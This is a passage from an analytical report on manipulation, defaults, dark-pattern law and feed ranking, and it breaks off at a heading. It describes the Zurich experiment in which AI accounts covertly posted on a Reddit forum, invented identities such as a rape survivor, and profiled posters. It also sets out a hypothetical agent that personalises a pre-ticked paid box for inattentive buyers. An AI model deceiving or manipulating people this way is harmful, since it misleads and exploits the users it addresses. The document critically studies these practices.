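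### An openly announced rule

Disclosing the method has limits even when the reader makes no mistakes. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He must report his findings honestly, but he chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and the judge knows what he chose.

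Without an investigation, she acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. With 100 defendants, it works like this:

1. All 30 guilty defendants get the result "guilty".
2. So do 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, since 70 × 3/7 = 30.
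3. The judge sees 60 "guilty" results and knows that half of them are correct. The probability of guilt is 30/60, or 50 percent, so she convicts all 60.
4. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

No openly announced rule can lead the judge to convict more than 60 percent of defendants. Her estimates of guilt must average 30 percent across all cases, and she convicts only when her estimate is at least 50 percent, so the share she convicts is at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent.

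Suppose the prosecutor hides his rule, and the judge trusts that "guilty" results occur only for guilty defendants. He can report "guilty" for all 100 defendants, and she will convict them all. If she had known the rule, she would have learned nothing from the reports and acquitted everyone. A judge who hears many cases might become suspicious, but someone buying one bicycle sees only one report.

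| What the judge receives | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 70% |
| The full truth | 30% | 100% |
| Results under the prosecutor's announced rule | 60% | 70% |
| "Guilty" every time, which she takes for honest | 100% | 30% |

Disclosure protects the judge from the outcome in the last row, but it doesn't make her more accurate than she would have been with no report, because the prosecutor has designed the investigation so that he gets all of the benefit.

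A marketplace could do the same with a "recommended" badge. Suppose 30 percent of its used bicycles are good, and buyers want at least an even chance of getting a good one. If the marketplace puts the badge on every good bicycle and on three in seven of the bad ones, and publishes this rule in full, it can sell 60 percent of its stock without deceiving anyone. A law meant to benefit buyers would have to affect which rule the marketplace chooses, perhaps by requiring it to publish the inspection results.

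The calculation also assumes that the announced rule is the one in use. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) relaxes this assumption in an example where a political leader tries to attract a firm's investment by having the central bank report on the economy. If the bank is certain to follow the announced rule, the leader chooses one that leaves the firm with an expected profit of 1/4, the same as without a report.

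Suppose instead that the leader has a one in three chance of secretly dictating the report. The firm is then warier, and the leader has to announce a fully truthful rule to get a large investment. The firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Some distrust can therefore help an audience that knows how likely interference is. By the same logic, an audit that only confirms that a platform follows its own published rule may benefit the platform more than its users.

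### Manipulation and power

The invented rival buyer wrongs one man in one sale. The complaint about the badge rule is different: one company sets the terms on which everybody buys. Benn and Lazar call the first kind of criticism interactional and the second structural. Interactional criticism rests on claims that individuals have in their own right, whether or not anyone else agrees. Structural criticism concerns how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources, and also covers effects that are small for each person but large in total. No individual has a claim to one particular distribution, so a society has to decide together which one it wants.

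Their target is the use of AI to collect people's data and influence them on the basis of it, as targeted advertising and news feeds do. They accept that some of this is manipulative, and they think that manipulation can be completely open. But they give several reasons to doubt that the manipulation of individuals explains most of what is objectionable:

- On their reading of the evidence, a targeted advertisement has only a small chance of changing what any one person does.
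- The stakes for that person are usually low, such as buying one product instead of another, and people seem harder to sway when more is at stake.
- Advertisers have always played on biases, so online targeting does not stand out much from the rest of the trade.

They make an exception when feeds and advertisements have shifted a person's whole view of the world, which they count as serious manipulation.

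Influence that changes few people's decisions can still have a large total effect, which Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation. A campaign that changes one vote in 500 among 10 million voters changes 20,000 votes, which could decide a close election. They mainly object that a few people have this much influence over everyone else and nobody has given them the authority to use it. Individual consent doesn't supply that authority, because a person gains little by refusing to share data once enough others have agreed. The public also can't check how well the influence works, since the companies hold the evidence. People who suspect that their opponents are controlled by someone else also have less reason to debate with them.

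Their view of exploitation has the same structure. One person's data is almost worthless on its own, so free services may be a fair exchange for it. But users as a group supply something very valuable, and if they could bargain together, they would demand more control and a larger share of the benefits.

Those who think the wrong lies in manipulation, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do, can reply that the harm to autonomy does not depend on large effects. The bicycle buyer also has a complaint against a particular seller, and he should not have to wait for society to agree on a fair distribution of power before anyone considers it.

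Benn and Lazar argue that manipulation is a more serious wrong when it is more likely to succeed. Manipulation is partly a form of disrespect, and they think an attempt that is unlikely to work shows less disrespect than one that is certain to work. Otherwise, everyone whom a mass campaign failed to sway would have nearly as strong a complaint as the victim of a scheme that was bound to work.

This answer suits a single advertisement better than an agent that can keep trying until something works. The evidence that effects are weak also predates today's conversational agents, which swayed many people in the trial by Sabour and colleagues. The case for treating manipulation as secondary is therefore weaker for agents that talk to people than for the advertisements and feeds that Benn and Lazar had in mind. Their structural argument still better explains what is wrong with an openly published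 ranking that nobody can escape, which may involve no manipulation at all.

It is less clear how to respond to this asymmetry. Benn and Lazar think that controlling the companies would take a strong central authority, but they don't trust either companies or governments with that much power. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, which Lazar co-wrote five years later, proposes relying on people's own agents instead. Platforms would disclose how they treat these agents, and the agents would identify their purpose and the people who authorised them.

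### Covert, asymmetric, both or neither

Covertness and asymmetry are matters of degree, but four clear cases show how they combine.

| | Roughly equal sides | Very unequal sides |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | A cycling club's labelled bot suggests a route for Sunday, and any member can suggest another or mute it | The only marketplace in town announces that it lists sellers who use its own delivery service first |
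| **Covert** | A club member has software praise his bicycle in the forum under a nickname, in a single post that others can answer | One operator praises a seller through five accounts that look like separate customers |

The club bot gives people little reason to complain. In the nickname case, disclosure would solve most of the problem, because members who learned that the praise came from the owner's software could discount it or argue with it as equals. Further disclosure would not help a small seller who already knows how the marketplace ranks listings. She needs another place to sell, a say in the ranking rule, or a legal limit on it.

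With the five accounts, the asymmetry helps keep the influence covert. The platform may be able to see that the accounts share an operator, but readers cannot, and the operator can vary the wording with almost no effort. If the operator would have posted the praise anyway, a notice revealing the connection would bring the buyer's odds back from 32:1 to 1:1. But the operator could still open fifty new accounts, which the platform would then have to trace as well.

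## How opaque nudges and manipulated defaults are identified

A pre-ticked delivery box on an order form is harder to judge than suspected fake reviews, where an investigator can look for the operator behind the accounts. The box contains no false statement, the buyer can see it, and it has to start either ticked or unticked.

A pre-ticked box is a default, the outcome when a user does nothing. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices without removing options or changing incentives much. A nudge is opaque if the people it affects cannot readily discover that it exists, what it is for or how it works. Default manipulation means setting a default that serves whoever sets it, against the user's own preference. It is a dark pattern, an interface design that deceives or steers users into choices they would not otherwise make.

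### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons people keep defaults: ease, endorsement and endowment. If a marketplace pre-ticks a $35 delivery box for a used bicycle, leaving it ticked takes no effort. The buyer may also read the tick as advice, perhaps assuming the marketplace knows that used bicycles are awkward to carry home. And because delivery is already included, removing it can feel like giving something up instead of saving $35.

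A pre-ticked delivery box can influence buyers through the effort of clearing it, the advice it seems to give, and the starting point it sets, and each calls for a different remedy. Letting buyers clear the box with one click addresses the effort, and disclosing that the seller ticked it makes the tick less convincing as advice. Neither changes the buyer's starting point, so a form with both may still sell more deliveries than one with the box unticked.

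*The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which preselecting an option had a larger effect when people had little time to decide, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. The ten-minute limit on the bicycle offer may therefore have helped to sell the delivery and the tune-up. Someone who tested the order form without the countdown would underestimate the effect of the ticked boxes.

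An ordinary default is the same for everyone, so one screenshot is enough to document it. A "hypernudge", a term coined by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, is harder to document. Ariobumi's *From Nudge to Hypernudge* describes it as a continuous loop in which a system monitors what a person does, predicts their behaviour and adjusts what they see. The paper also cites four features that the researcher Stuart Mills uses to distinguish hypernudges from ordinary nudges: they are personalised, change in real time, rely on prediction and are easily hidden. For example, a system might tick the delivery box only for buyers who scroll quickly, and stop once they begin to notice.

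### How strong defaults are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 data sets covering 73,675 people. Each data set compared an opt-out version of a choice, where the option was preselected, with an opt-in version, where people had to select it themselves. Preselection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. Results varied widely, with a clear increase in 46 data sets, no clear effect in ten and a decrease in two. Effects were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

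Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled studies of many kinds of nudge and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied that the average was so high largely because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. They reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several statistical models of publication bias, giving the most weight to those that best predict the data. They ran it once on all the results and once on only the most precise result from each study.

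| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected effect | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, which includes defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The reply's title is too sweeping for defaults. Maier and colleagues call the evidence on structural nudges undecided, and their corrected estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of 0.43. They also found signs that effects differ between nudges, so some may work even if the average is near zero. In a second reply to Mertens and colleagues, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also doubted that one average could describe such different interventions.

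Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own data for publication bias with an older method. It suggested that studies with large effects were missing, and correcting for this raised their estimate from 0.68 to 0.80. They advise caution about this result because the studies differ so much. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* points out that corrections for bias can go wrong if they rest on false assumptions about how much bias there is.

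Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem by obtaining the complete trial records of two organisations that test nudges for governments in the United States. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* summarises the comparison. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the two organisations' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people. Most of these trials changed the wording of letters, emails and other messages, so they do not show how much smaller a default's effect becomes at scale.

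The average effect of defaults is probably well above zero, but effects vary widely. An investigator therefore can't tell from the literature alone whether a particular pre-ticked box changed anyone's decision, and has to measure that box's effect.

### When a nudge counts as transparent

In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), the philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes openness about a type of nudge from openness about each use of it. A marketplace is open about the type if it states in its help pages that sellers may preselect delivery, and open about a particular use if it notes beside the box that this seller preselected it. Bovens thinks openness about the type is not enough, but requiring a notice with every use may be too much to ask, since the notices may stop the nudge from working. His intermediate standard is that a watchful person should be able to recognise each use when it occurs.

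The ticked delivery box meets this standard because a careful buyer can see it and guess why it is there. A personalised box fails it because even a careful buyer sees only his own form and cannot tell that the next buyer's box was empty. A general statement that the marketplace "personalises your experience" would disclose the type of nudge but would not help him recognise this instance of it.

Pelle Guldborg Hansen and Andreas Maaløe Jespersen proposed a grid in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013). They ask whether a nudge works through automatic behaviour or prompts people to think, and whether the people affected can reasonably be expected to see its aim and its means. The grid can be filled with examples from an order form:

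| | Aim and means are apparent | Aim and means are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on automatic behaviour** | Free collection is visibly preselected | Paid delivery is preselected in a folded menu that few buyers open |
| **Works on deliberate choice** | The form asks, "Collection is free. Do you want delivery for $35?" | The form adds a $60 courier that nobody is expected to choose, so that $35 looks cheap |

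Hansen and Jespersen regard opaque nudges as manipulation of behaviour when they work through automatic thinking, and as manipulation of choice when they engage deliberate thinking. The distinction between automatic and deliberate thinking is less secure than the one between transparent and opaque nudges. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately.

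Both tests also leave out who benefits. A visibly ticked $35 delivery option passes Bovens's test and belongs in the left-hand column, even if most buyers would rather collect the bicycle. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* treats disclosing the intention behind a default as only one of the features that affect its legitimacy. To find out whether a visible default works against the people who keep it, an auditor needs evidence about what they wanted.

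### An audit in five steps

Suppose the marketplace agrees to an experiment on the order form for used bicycles. It randomly divides 1,200 buyers into four equal groups and offers every buyer a choice between free collection and delivery for $35. All figures are invented.

| What the buyers saw | Buyers | Took delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery already ticked | 300 | 186 (62%) |
| Delivery not ticked | 300 | 66 (22%) |
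| Delivery and collection side by side, with neither selected | 300 | 84 (28%) |
| The same side-by-side form, after a full explanation of the cost and effort of each | 300 | 75 (25%) |

1. **Compare the form with a neutral layout.** The side-by-side form makes the buyer choose. With delivery ticked, uptake is 34 percentage points higher than on this form (62 against 28).

2. **Reverse the default.** The gap between the ticked and unticked forms is 40 points. The unticked form is only 6 points below the neutral one, so most of the gap comes from the tick.

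3. **Measure the cost of opting out.** Keeping delivery takes no clicks. Removing it takes three, including a page that warns of "collection problems". Of the 300 buyers who saw the ticked box, 150 tried to remove delivery and 36 of them gave up. An auditor should record these failed attempts, because the sales figures count all 36 as customers who took delivery.

4. **Ask informed users what they prefer.** Of the buyers who received a full explanation, 25 percent chose delivery. If the groups are alike, about 75 of the 300 buyers with the ticked box would also have wanted it. But 186 paid for it, so at least 111 paid for a delivery they would have declined with better information.

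5. **Check who gains.** Those 111 buyers spent $3,885 on unwanted deliveries. If each delivery costs the seller $20, sellers made $1,665 from them.

Together these results make a strong case for default manipulation. The size of the effect alone would not have been enough, because preselecting free collection might influence buyers just as much, yet it would cost them nothing and match what three quarters of them want when informed. The difficulty of opting out is also stronger evidence than the preselected box, since a seller who believed that buyers wanted delivery would have little reason to make it hard to remove.

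No layout is neutral. Buyers may favour whichever button comes first, so the auditor should vary the order at random. The explanation shown to the fourth group could also push people one way, so its wording needs as much scrutiny as the form. Usually only the platform can run such a test on real buyers. Outsiders have to recruit volunteers or create test accounts, which may not behave like buyers who urgently need a bicycle.

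A comparison of average uptake can miss a manipulated default when the agent personalises the form. Suppose the agent ticks the box for only the 60 of 300 buyers it predicts will overlook the tick, and 51 of them (85 percent) pay for delivery. Of the other 240, who see an empty box, 48 choose delivery. Total uptake is 99 out of 300, or 33 percent. That is only 5 points above the neutral form, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. To detect the effect on the targeted buyers, the auditor needs a record of which form each buyer saw, and has to show the neutral form to a random half of the buyers the agent would have targeted.

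### Legal tests for interfaces

European law sets no fixed threshold for the difference in buyers' choices between a ticked and an unticked form. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through the way they build, arrange or run their interfaces. It also forbids any other interface that materially hinders users from choosing freely and with the facts in front of them. The difficulty of removing delivery and the gap between what buyers did and what informed buyers wanted would both be relevant evidence.

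But Article 25 does not apply to practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Directive covers most of what businesses do to sell things to consumers, so Article 25 applies to far less of a marketplace than its wording suggests. A practice excluded from Article 25 may still be illegal. Under the Directive, authorities generally ask whether a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and comparing it with a neutral layout helps answer that question.

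The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit any trader, from a small web shop to a large platform, from running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

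An annex to the proposal would ban certain designs in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ten banned designs include false claims of low stock, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. An authority would not have to measure how many people these designs misled. This matters because dark patterns appear to be common. A 2022 Commission study found at least one on 97 percent of the most popular websites and apps, according to *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement by the European consumer organisation BEUC in support of the proposal.

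In the bicycle sale, the $20 tune-up looks like a pre-ticked add-on, but Article 10 would bind traders, and a private person selling one bicycle is not normally a trader. To apply the article, an authority would have to show that the marketplace or the company hosting the agent was responsible for the pre-ticked box.

The relationship between the two laws is also unclear. The proposal would treat references to the old Directive as references to the new regulation. Read literally, this would extend the carve-out from Article 25 to interface practices covered by Article 10, even on large platforms. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) asks legislators to clarify the overlap.

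Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the blacklist. Her main objection is that the proposal would make companies provide an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, but let them leave those features on by default. The research on defaults supports this objection, since many people are likely to leave the features on. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it could disrupt business models. Among people who supported EU action in its consultation, 58 percent preferred to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that companies will use the off switch as a defence against charges of manipulation.

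Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, approve of the power to extend the list but think it is too narrow because it covers only digital practices, not the rest of the blacklist. Before the proposal appeared, the DSA Observatory (2026) had called for a more general rule treating the exploitation of digital asymmetry as a breach of a trader's professional duties. Such a rule would suit the case of the agent that ticks the box only for inattentive buyers, because an authority could object to how the agent's predictions are used without first identifying the design as a named practice.

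### Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it used deceptive designs to sign people up for its Prime subscription and made cancelling difficult. According to the complaint, a customer could join with one or two clicks, but cancelling online took at least six clicks across four pages, with fifteen options. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

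Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Shortly before the trial, the judge had ruled that Amazon broke the law by collecting billing details before disclosing the subscription's terms.

The difficulty of opting out is the clearest evidence in this case, because anyone can count the clicks and compare them with the number needed to join. Amazon also gained from every month that a customer failed to cancel. What customers wanted is harder to establish, since many people value Prime and would have joined through a plain form. The settlement used low usage as an indirect sign, providing automatic refunds for people who had joined through one of the disputed pages and then made little use of Prime's benefits.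 Low usage is a reasonable guide to who had not wanted the subscription, but it misses customers who joined by accident and then used Prime because they were paying for it.

The FTC could document Amazon Prime's pages because they were much the same for everyone. Ariobumi doubts that enforcement against one violation at a time can keep up with systems that continually change what each person sees.

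### GitHub's automatic reviewer

GitHub hosts code repositories, where programmers propose changes (pull requests) for others to review. On 20 July 2026, it made Code Quality generally available. When a customer enabled Code Quality on a repository, GitHub also created rules that automatically requested a review of each pull request from Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Copilot also reviewed drafts, and it reviewed a pull request again whenever someone added to it.

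GitHub later reversed this, saying users had told it that adding a reviewer should be their choice. Enabling Code Quality no longer adds Copilot, and GitHub switched off the three settings wherever customers had not changed the rules it created. Customers who want automatic reviews can turn them back on.

The original setting has some marks of default manipulation. Turning on one product also turned on automatic use of another, and GitHub bills Copilot reviews to the customer's Copilot plan. GitHub could therefore gain from reviews nobody had requested. Some customers complained, but GitHub did not publish how many objected or how many found the reviews useful.

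Other facts point to an ordinary product default. The rules had a plain name, "Code Quality Copilot review for default branch", and customers could edit them. Copilot's reviews also appeared on the pull requests. A watchful administrator could have found both the setting and its cause, which meets Bovens's standard. GitHub's notice describes no obstacle comparable to Amazon's four cancellation pages.

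On this evidence, the setting was a self-serving default that GitHub should have presented as a choice, but calling it manipulation goes too far. That judgement would change if internal records showed that GitHub switched on automatic reviews because it expected most customers to refuse them when asked. GitHub could have measured how many would refuse by asking a random group of new customers to choose yes or no.

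The reversal also changed a default. Some customers had presumably left the rules alone because they liked the reviews, and others because they had never noticed the rules. GitHub could not tell the two groups apart from an unedited setting, so it switched the reviews off for both. Programmers who contribute to a repository but do not administer it had no say in either change. They could ignore Copilot's comments on their work, but only an administrator could stop the reviews.

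## Undisclosed accounts and ranking in feeds and forums

Programmers on GitHub could see that Copilot had written the reviews of their code, but an automated account in a discussion forum can pass for an ordinary member, and the people who argue with it may never find out.

The best-documented case comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply makes them reconsider. The forum bans undisclosed bots and AI-generated comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there to measure how well language models persuade people who think they are talking to another person.

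### The Zurich experiment

The researchers have not made their names public. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, sets out how they produced each reply:

1. A language model screened out posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. The system randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. Generic replies came from models that saw only the post. For personalised replies, the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Community-aligned replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
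3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies.
4. Another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons to produce a winner.
5. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

Many replies included invented personal histories. The moderators' later announcement, archived as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The model's instructions for guessing personal traits also included the false claim that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

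Posters on r/changemyview knew the accounts were trying to change their minds, since everyone who replies there is supposed to try. But they did not know that software was writing the replies, that a research team was running it, that it might have a profile of them, or that the experiences it described had never happened. The influence was covert because many people would have weighed a survivor's story differently if they had known it was made up.

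The published counts differ. The abstract covers only 1,061 posts because the researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments, but *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions in the archive that the moderators released. It is unclear why 251 comments are missing, though some may have disappeared when Reddit removed accounts.

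The researchers started with 34 accounts. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 stayed active for months. The archive covers 33 accounts, so it must include some of the hidden ones, whose comments forum members may never have seen.

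### How far to trust the success rates

| Replies | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded from these figures that their AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But they had randomised only the three AI conditions. Human members chose which posts to answer, while the AI was steered away from recent events and each of its replies was picked as the best of 16 drafts. Part of the gap may come from the choice of posts and the effort behind each reply.

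The researchers also dropped every post that was later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. If unconvinced posters deleted their posts more often than convinced ones, this exclusion raised the success rate. Assuming three groups of equal size, the 478 posts produced about 70 deltas, which is less than 7 percent of all 1,061 posts. The final tally in The Decoder's article, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, gives a similar rate of 7.7 percent, though it may include comments that Reddit had hidden. Both rates are well above the human rate but less than half those of the two best conditions in the table.

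A delta is a loose measure of persuasion. People award it publicly, in a forum they joined to reconsider their views, and the researchers ran no follow-up survey to find out whether the new views lasted. Forum members also objected that some posters may have been bots themselves. The researchers decided not to publish a full paper, and the archive doesn't record which condition each comment belonged to, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis.

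The comparison among the AI conditions is more reliable because the researchers did randomise it. The profiling that most angered the moderators, which gave the AI guesses about the poster's traits, added only 1.2 percentage points to the success rate, and that difference could easily be chance.

The experiment had no group of posters who knew they were reading AI-generated text, so it can't show how much the secrecy contributed. It also can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented life stories.

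### The dispute over consent

In their defence, the researchers wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary". Earlier studies had mostly used paid volunteers in artificial settings, and people who have agreed to join a persuasion study may be more guarded than they would be with a real manipulator. The researchers had read every comment before it was posted. They described their 10 to 15 posts a day as negligible beside the forum's 7,000, and they thought the subject important enough to justify breaking the rules.

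The moderators replied that they would have refused if anyone had asked. They noted that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who had not consented. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without returning to the ethics commission. The commission had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. It later formally warned the principal investigator, while the university maintained that the risks had been minimal.

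The moderators stressed harm to the community as well as to individuals. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asking whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. This harm affects even people the accounts never replied to, whether or not the arguments changed anyone's mind.

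The researchers were right that nobody can measure how people respond to undisclosed AI after pointing it out to them, but they could still have asked for consent. They could have invited members to accept occasional AI replies over several months, without saying which replies those would be. The volunteers would have been a little more suspicious than usual, and the results less natural. That would have been a real drawback, but a modest one compared with experimenting on a whole forum against its rules.

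### What the accounts wrote

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the rhetoric of the 1,532 archived comments.

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Referred to the reader's identity or claimed one for the writer | 67.2% |
| Referred to the reader's identity | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Appealed to outside sources | 74.8% |
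| Claimed credentials | 3.9% |
| Disagreed with or corrected the reader | 93.3% |
| Agreed with or conceded something to the reader | 72.6% |

The share of comments with an invented identity is closer to 43 percent, though the 67 percent is easy to mistake for it. The label for the reader's identity is also broad. In one of their examples, Jaidka and Ahmed apply it because of the word "teenagers" in a comment about why young people seek mental health diagnoses, whether or not the poster was a teenager. The figure for personal experience is more informative. Software has no personal experience, so about two thirds of the comments relied on something that could not be true.

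Jaidka and Ahmed compare the AI accounts with human commenters in earlier studies of the same forum. In those studies, most human counter-arguments contained no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. People also agreed and disagreed about equally often. The AI accounts claimed authority in nearly every comment and disagreed far more than they agreed. The comparison is rough because the human comments came from other discussions. The forum's requirement that direct replies challenge the poster may explain part of the 93 percent.

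These percentages measure how often the accounts used each tactic. To learn whether a tactic worked, researchers would have to compare comments that earned deltas with comments that didn't, ideally in the same discussions.

### Whether a label would have been enough

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules alone cannot deal with accounts like these, and call for independent audits of how AI systems build credibility. They can't test this conclusion with their data, since none of the comments carried a label.

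A label would probably have worked very well against the invented identities, because "I am a survivor" is no longer persuasive when it is labeled as written by software. Requiring disclosure comes close to banning this tactic, as it does with the fake reviews in the bicycle sale.

Labeling the accounts as AI would have weakened the other tactics less. A poster who knew that an AI was replying still could not tell that it had a profile of them, or that the reply had been chosen over 15 others. An appeal to an outside study can mislead readers whether a person or an AI makes it, and most people won't take the time to check one in a forum comment. Disclosing the methods would reveal the profile and the selection process, but only an audit could establish whether the accounts habitually misused their sources.

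The case also supports Jaidka and Ahmed's conclusion because the researchers knew the forum required disclosure and ignored the rule. An operator with worse motives would be unlikely to follow it either. A disclosure rule protects people from such operators only if somebody can find the accounts that break it.

### Experiments on ranking

A ranking system can influence people without a single fake account or false statement.

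Many people first learned of this from a 2014 study at Facebook, in which researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in people's News Feeds and checked whether those people then wrote differently. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* describes the public outcry over consent that followed. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) studied the spread of emotion on Twitter by observing a random sample of users without changing their feeds. Observation avoids the ethical problem but makes it harder to tell whether a feed changed someone's mood or merely matched it.

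For years only the platforms could run such experiments. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran one without the platform, using a browser extension that rearranged X's feed as it loaded. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension treated a post with at least four as polarising.

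The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who agreed to take part in the summer of 2024. After three ordinary days, the extension spent a week pushing polarising posts down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others. Each of these groups had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

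- With fewer polarising posts, ratings were 2.1 points warmer than in the control group (95 percent interval 0.2 to 4.1).
- With more of them, ratings were 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8).

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. They took the ratings right after the week ended, so the comparison doesn't show how long the shifts lasted. Surveys inside the feed also showed anger moving by about 5 points out of 100 in the expected direction, but the effect on emotions had faded by the final survey.

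The second treatment added posts as well as reordering them. X doesn't give outsiders access to all its posts, so the extension inserted polarising posts from other participants' feeds. The result therefore shows the effect of having more polarising posts in a feed, whatever their source.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the "Following" feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. They analysed the results separately by the feed people had used before. The table shows how people who switched feeds differed from those who stayed on their old feed, in percentage points.

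| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Neither switch detectably affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

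Gauthier and colleagues suggest a reason for the lopsided result. People who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists it showed them. A "Following" feed also shows posts from those accounts, so people still see them after switching the algorithm off. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from switching the algorithm off.

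But the 24 percent who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, so they may react differently to a change of feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not adjust for others, such as a wish for control. The effect also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and X may have changed its algorithm since 2023.

Partisan hostility changed in the first experiment on X but not in the second, which may be because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, while the choice between X's two feeds changes the whole mixture of posts, including how much entertainment and news people see. Both experiments found shifts of a few points, which are too small for most individuals to notice but could matter across a platform with millions of users.

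### When ranking is covert

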